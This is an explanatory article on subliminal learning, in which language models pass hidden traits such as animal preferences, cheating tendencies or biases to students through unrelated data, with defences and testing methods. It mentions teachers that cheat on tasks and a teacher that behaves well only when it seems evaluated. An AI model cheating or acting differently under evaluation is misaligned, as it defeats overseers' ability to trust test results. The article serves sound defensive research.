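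The theorem gives the direction in which a student moves but not how far, so the student might not move towards the teacher at all. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained small image-recognition networks on a teacher's ordinary outputs for one task and looked for a hidden fault in another task. One type of network passed on some of the fault, and another passed on almost none. How much of the teacher's change a student picks up depends on how visible that change is in the outputs the student copies.

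### Where real training departs from the theorem

The guarantee covers only the first step of training, and real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens after that step in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They gave the network three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained one copy, the teacher, to classify digits. They then trained a student with the same starting parameters only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% from guessing.

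In about 78% of training steps, the student's update pointed partly in the direction that improves digit reading. The overlap was tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each update, digit-reading accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still matched the extra outputs just as well. The effect of a very small overlap can therefore add up over a whole training run. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion mathematically in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. They show that the exact guarantee holds for only one step, but part of the alignment remains afterward.

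The theorem also assumes that the teacher has barely moved from the shared starting point. In Zhang and Chen's networks, transfer grew as the teacher learned more, then weakened once the teacher had moved too far from that point. A commercial chatbot has usually moved a long way from its base model.

The owl experiment doesn't quite fit the theorem, because the teacher's preference for owls came from an instruction, which changes no parameters. Its student was also trained only on the words the teacher produced, whereas the theorem assumes a student trained on the teacher's full outputs, including the probability of every word it didn't produce. Most data cleaning has the same limitation, since the developer receives only finished text, then filters it and mixes it with other documents. Most successor models also don't share a starting point with the external model, which is the biggest departure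 from the theorem's assumptions.

### What carries the trait

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that the trait passes from teacher to student through entangled tokens, which are tokens whose probabilities rise together. A model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand internal dimensions in which to represent them, so the representations of some unrelated tokens may have to overlap. Raising the probability of "owl" would then also raise that of a number such as "087". The teacher would write 087 slightly too often, and a student that learned to do the same would come to favour owls. When Zur and colleagues told a Qwen model that it loved the number 23, the probability that it would name cats as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%.

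Readers of the post pointed out that the effect had weakened greatly when Cloud and colleagues rearranged the numbers within each answer, even though this leaves every 087 in the data. Zur and colleagues also found that blocking improbable tokens reduced the success rate from 60% to about 28%, so these tokens seem to be only part of the cause.

Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the effect persists when the training data contains no entangled tokens, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They traced the effect to a small number of divergence tokens, where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Hiding these from the student during training removed most of the effect. This locates the signal in the data but doesn't explain how a different digit makes a model like owls.

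Blank and colleagues propose an explanation based on steering vectors. A model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, and a steering vector is a fixed list that can change the model's behaviour when added to them. They found that an instruction to love an animal works much like adding such a vector. The vector slightly changes everything the teacher writes, including the numbers it generates, and the easiest way for the student to imitate those changes is to learn a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote, nearly all of the effect disappeared. When they added it to a teacher that had no instruction, the effect came back. This would also explain why a shared base model matters, because different models represent the same concept with different vectors.

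The feature of the data that carries a trait may vary between models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones, preserving only how often the teacher had used each number. In Pythia, a family of small research models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. In OLMo models, only 5% to 36% remained, which is closer to what Cloud and colleagues found when they rearranged the numbers.

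### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Most of these experiments fine-tuned the student with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the model's original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. If W₀ is one of the model's tables of parameters, the corrected table is

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

Here α controls the strength of the correction and r is its rank. A higher rank allows a more complicated correction. Full fine-tuning of a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns adjusts all 16 million parameters. At rank 8, B has 4,000 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,000 columns, so training adjusts only 64,000 numbers.

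In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. For Qwen, it peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One student trained with Qwen's usual system prompt named wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt and 13% with an empty one, compared with 9% for the untrained model. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of how people fine-tune.

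Later work supports the claim about prompts better than the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reproduces their curve, but when it tunes the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak in the middle disappears and the lowest ranks transfer the trait most strongly. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that even at high ranks, restricting LoRA to a model's early layers strengthened transfer for all five animals tested.

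Blank and colleagues also saw no effect with full fine-tuning in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. But Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million parameters, and Kitkana and Arora's digit network didn't use LoRA either. LoRA clearly makes the effect easier to produce, but calling it an "artifact" now seems too strong. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the original GPT-4.1 results depended on LoRA.

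### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues also tested how much teacher and student need to have in common. They gave each teacher a favourite animal and trained students on numbers it generated, under many settings. The second column of the table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The third shows the typical rise in that probability, in percentage points, among those students only.

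| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore does not require a shared starting point, contrary to the early claim that it occurs only between models with the same base. Chance alone would rarely have produced even a third as many successes as in the last row. But the researchers searched many settings to find the effect without a shared start, and it is usually far smaller. One exception was a student that gained 61 points from a teacher with different starting parameters and data order. All of these models are tiny by current standards.

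Ordinary prose has produced stronger transfer between unrelated models. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, passed favourable attitudes towards subjects such as Catholicism and New York City from a Gemma model to Qwen and OLMo models, after removing text that mentioned the subjects. However, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, point out that the remaining text still had associations with those subjects. A text can suggest New York without naming it, and any model could learn from that. Some of this transfer probably came from visible content that the filter missed.

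### Rewritten documents compared with number lists

A teacher model that continues a list of random numbers can choose almost any number, so its traits can easily influence the output. One might expect rewriting a web page to remove that influence, because the model has to follow the page.

Gisler and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. The teacher, which had a preference for a particular animal, wrote multiple paraphrases of 1,000 sentences about other things, such as microscopes. A second model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. The researchers fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. The table shows how much more often this student named the animal than one trained on a neutral model's paraphrases.

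| Teacher's favourite | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (could be chance) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

In another version, the teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults about them. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A faithfulness check like those developers use on rewritten pages would have passed nearly all of this text. A second judge model rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. The researchers read the rejected paraphrases of the dolphin insults and found that seven softened or reversed the insult. They did no broader human check of the paraphrases, so some small differences in meaning may have gone undetected.

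Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, found the same with news summaries, using Qwen2.5 7B as both teacher and student. A liking for whales passed to the student almost completely, while a liking for giraffes didn't pass at all. Following a source text therefore gives only partial and unpredictable protection.

These experiments differ considerably from a normal cleaning job. A strong instruction gave the teacher its trait, every training example came from that teacher, and Gisler and colleagues trained on the same examples ten times. A successor model trained mostly on original pages, and on each rewrite only once or twice, should pick up much less of the trait. Methods that keep human wording as the training target, such as back-translation and deleting lines, should be safer still. But a model's choice of which texts to keep could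 in principle pass on a trait, since Blank and colleagues cite work in which careful selection alone gave a student a new bias.

### Which developers should worry

Subliminal learning poses little risk to a developer who uses another company's model to rewrite web pages and then pretrains a successor model from scratch. The two models start from different parameters, and probably differ in architecture and training data too. Most large pretraining projects fit this description, including Nvidia's use of Mistral NeMo. False statements and slanted wording that are visible in the text are a much bigger risk.

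A laboratory that rewrites data with its own earlier model reproduces the conditions of the owl experiment if it then fine-tunes the same base model that the rewriter came from. This is common. Wang and colleagues did it with GPT-3, and Nguyen and colleagues did it with Llama 2 70B. If the laboratory instead pretrains a new model from scratch on a similar corpus, the case is closer to the third row of Tang and colleagues' table, where transfer was possible but weak.

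Small teams can accidentally choose a teacher that shares a base model with their student, which is the riskier case. For example, a team that used one of DeepSeek's Qwen-based reasoning models to write training data for a Qwen model might think it had chosen an unrelated teacher. Commercial providers often don't reveal which of their models share a checkpoint. Recording each model's base in the data's provenance record, where the maker has published it, would help teams spot these matches.

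A student can also acquire traits other than a favourite animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that students can partly acquire skills, habits that appear only in certain situations, and a tendency to cheat at a task. The student never matched the teacher, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the student. Still, a laboratory whose earlier model had learned to cheat on programming tests should hesitate to use that model to write data for the next model from the same base, however clean the data looks.

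### Testing the successor model

As with visible bias, the most useful test compares a student trained on the external model's text with one trained on the original documents, or on rewrites by a model without the suspected trait. Comparing the student only with itself before training can mislead. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even data from a teacher with no preference shifts a student's preferences. It also found that traits can rise and fall during training, so a single test at the end may miss a change that appeared in an earlier checkpoint.

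The developer needs to ask each question many times, because a model's replies vary. Gisler and colleagues asked 50 questions 200 times each. When the answer must be one of a few words, the developer can instead read the probability that the model gives to each word, which shows small shifts that would rarely change the answer.

Test results depend as much on the wording around the questions as on the questions themselves. Nief and colleagues' wolf student would have looked almost normal if tested with an empty system prompt. Egan and colleagues saw little sign of some traits until they asked the student to reason step by step, as it had in training. A developer should therefore test with the prompt and format used in training, then with those that real users will encounter.

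The questions should also cover more than the teacher's exact trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes moves more towards a related trait than towards the teacher's own. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often chose the wolverine. For the traits that matter in practice, this means asking about many political figures and countries, and testing for dishonesty, cheating or willingness to cause harm with a wide range of open questions and realistic tasks.

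All of these tests require some idea of what to look for. Egan and colleagues developed a method for finding a trait that nobody has named. The developer has one teacher write data for several different tasks and fine-tunes a copy of the same base model on each. Every copy's parameters change in their own way as it learns its task, but a trait of the teacher should push all of them in roughly the same direction. If Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes differ between tasks, the estimated direction of the trait is

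û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the copies disagree. Egan and colleagues then amplified the student's change along the direction û and asked it unrelated questions, such as the capital of France. At the right strength, the student began to mention the teacher's favourite animal. Reducing the change along û removed the preference without harming the student's task performance.

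The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find, so a person still has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences in one Qwen model, and they used the same instruction to produce the trait in every task. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes another approach, which reads acquired traits from the student's LoRA correction and doesn't need the training data.

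These tests could all miss a trait that appears only in rare situations. Cloud and colleagues are most concerned about a teacher that behaves well whenever it seems to be under evaluation, since its student might learn to do the same. Developers who have doubts about a teacher can avoid most of the problem by using a model built on a different base model to write the data.
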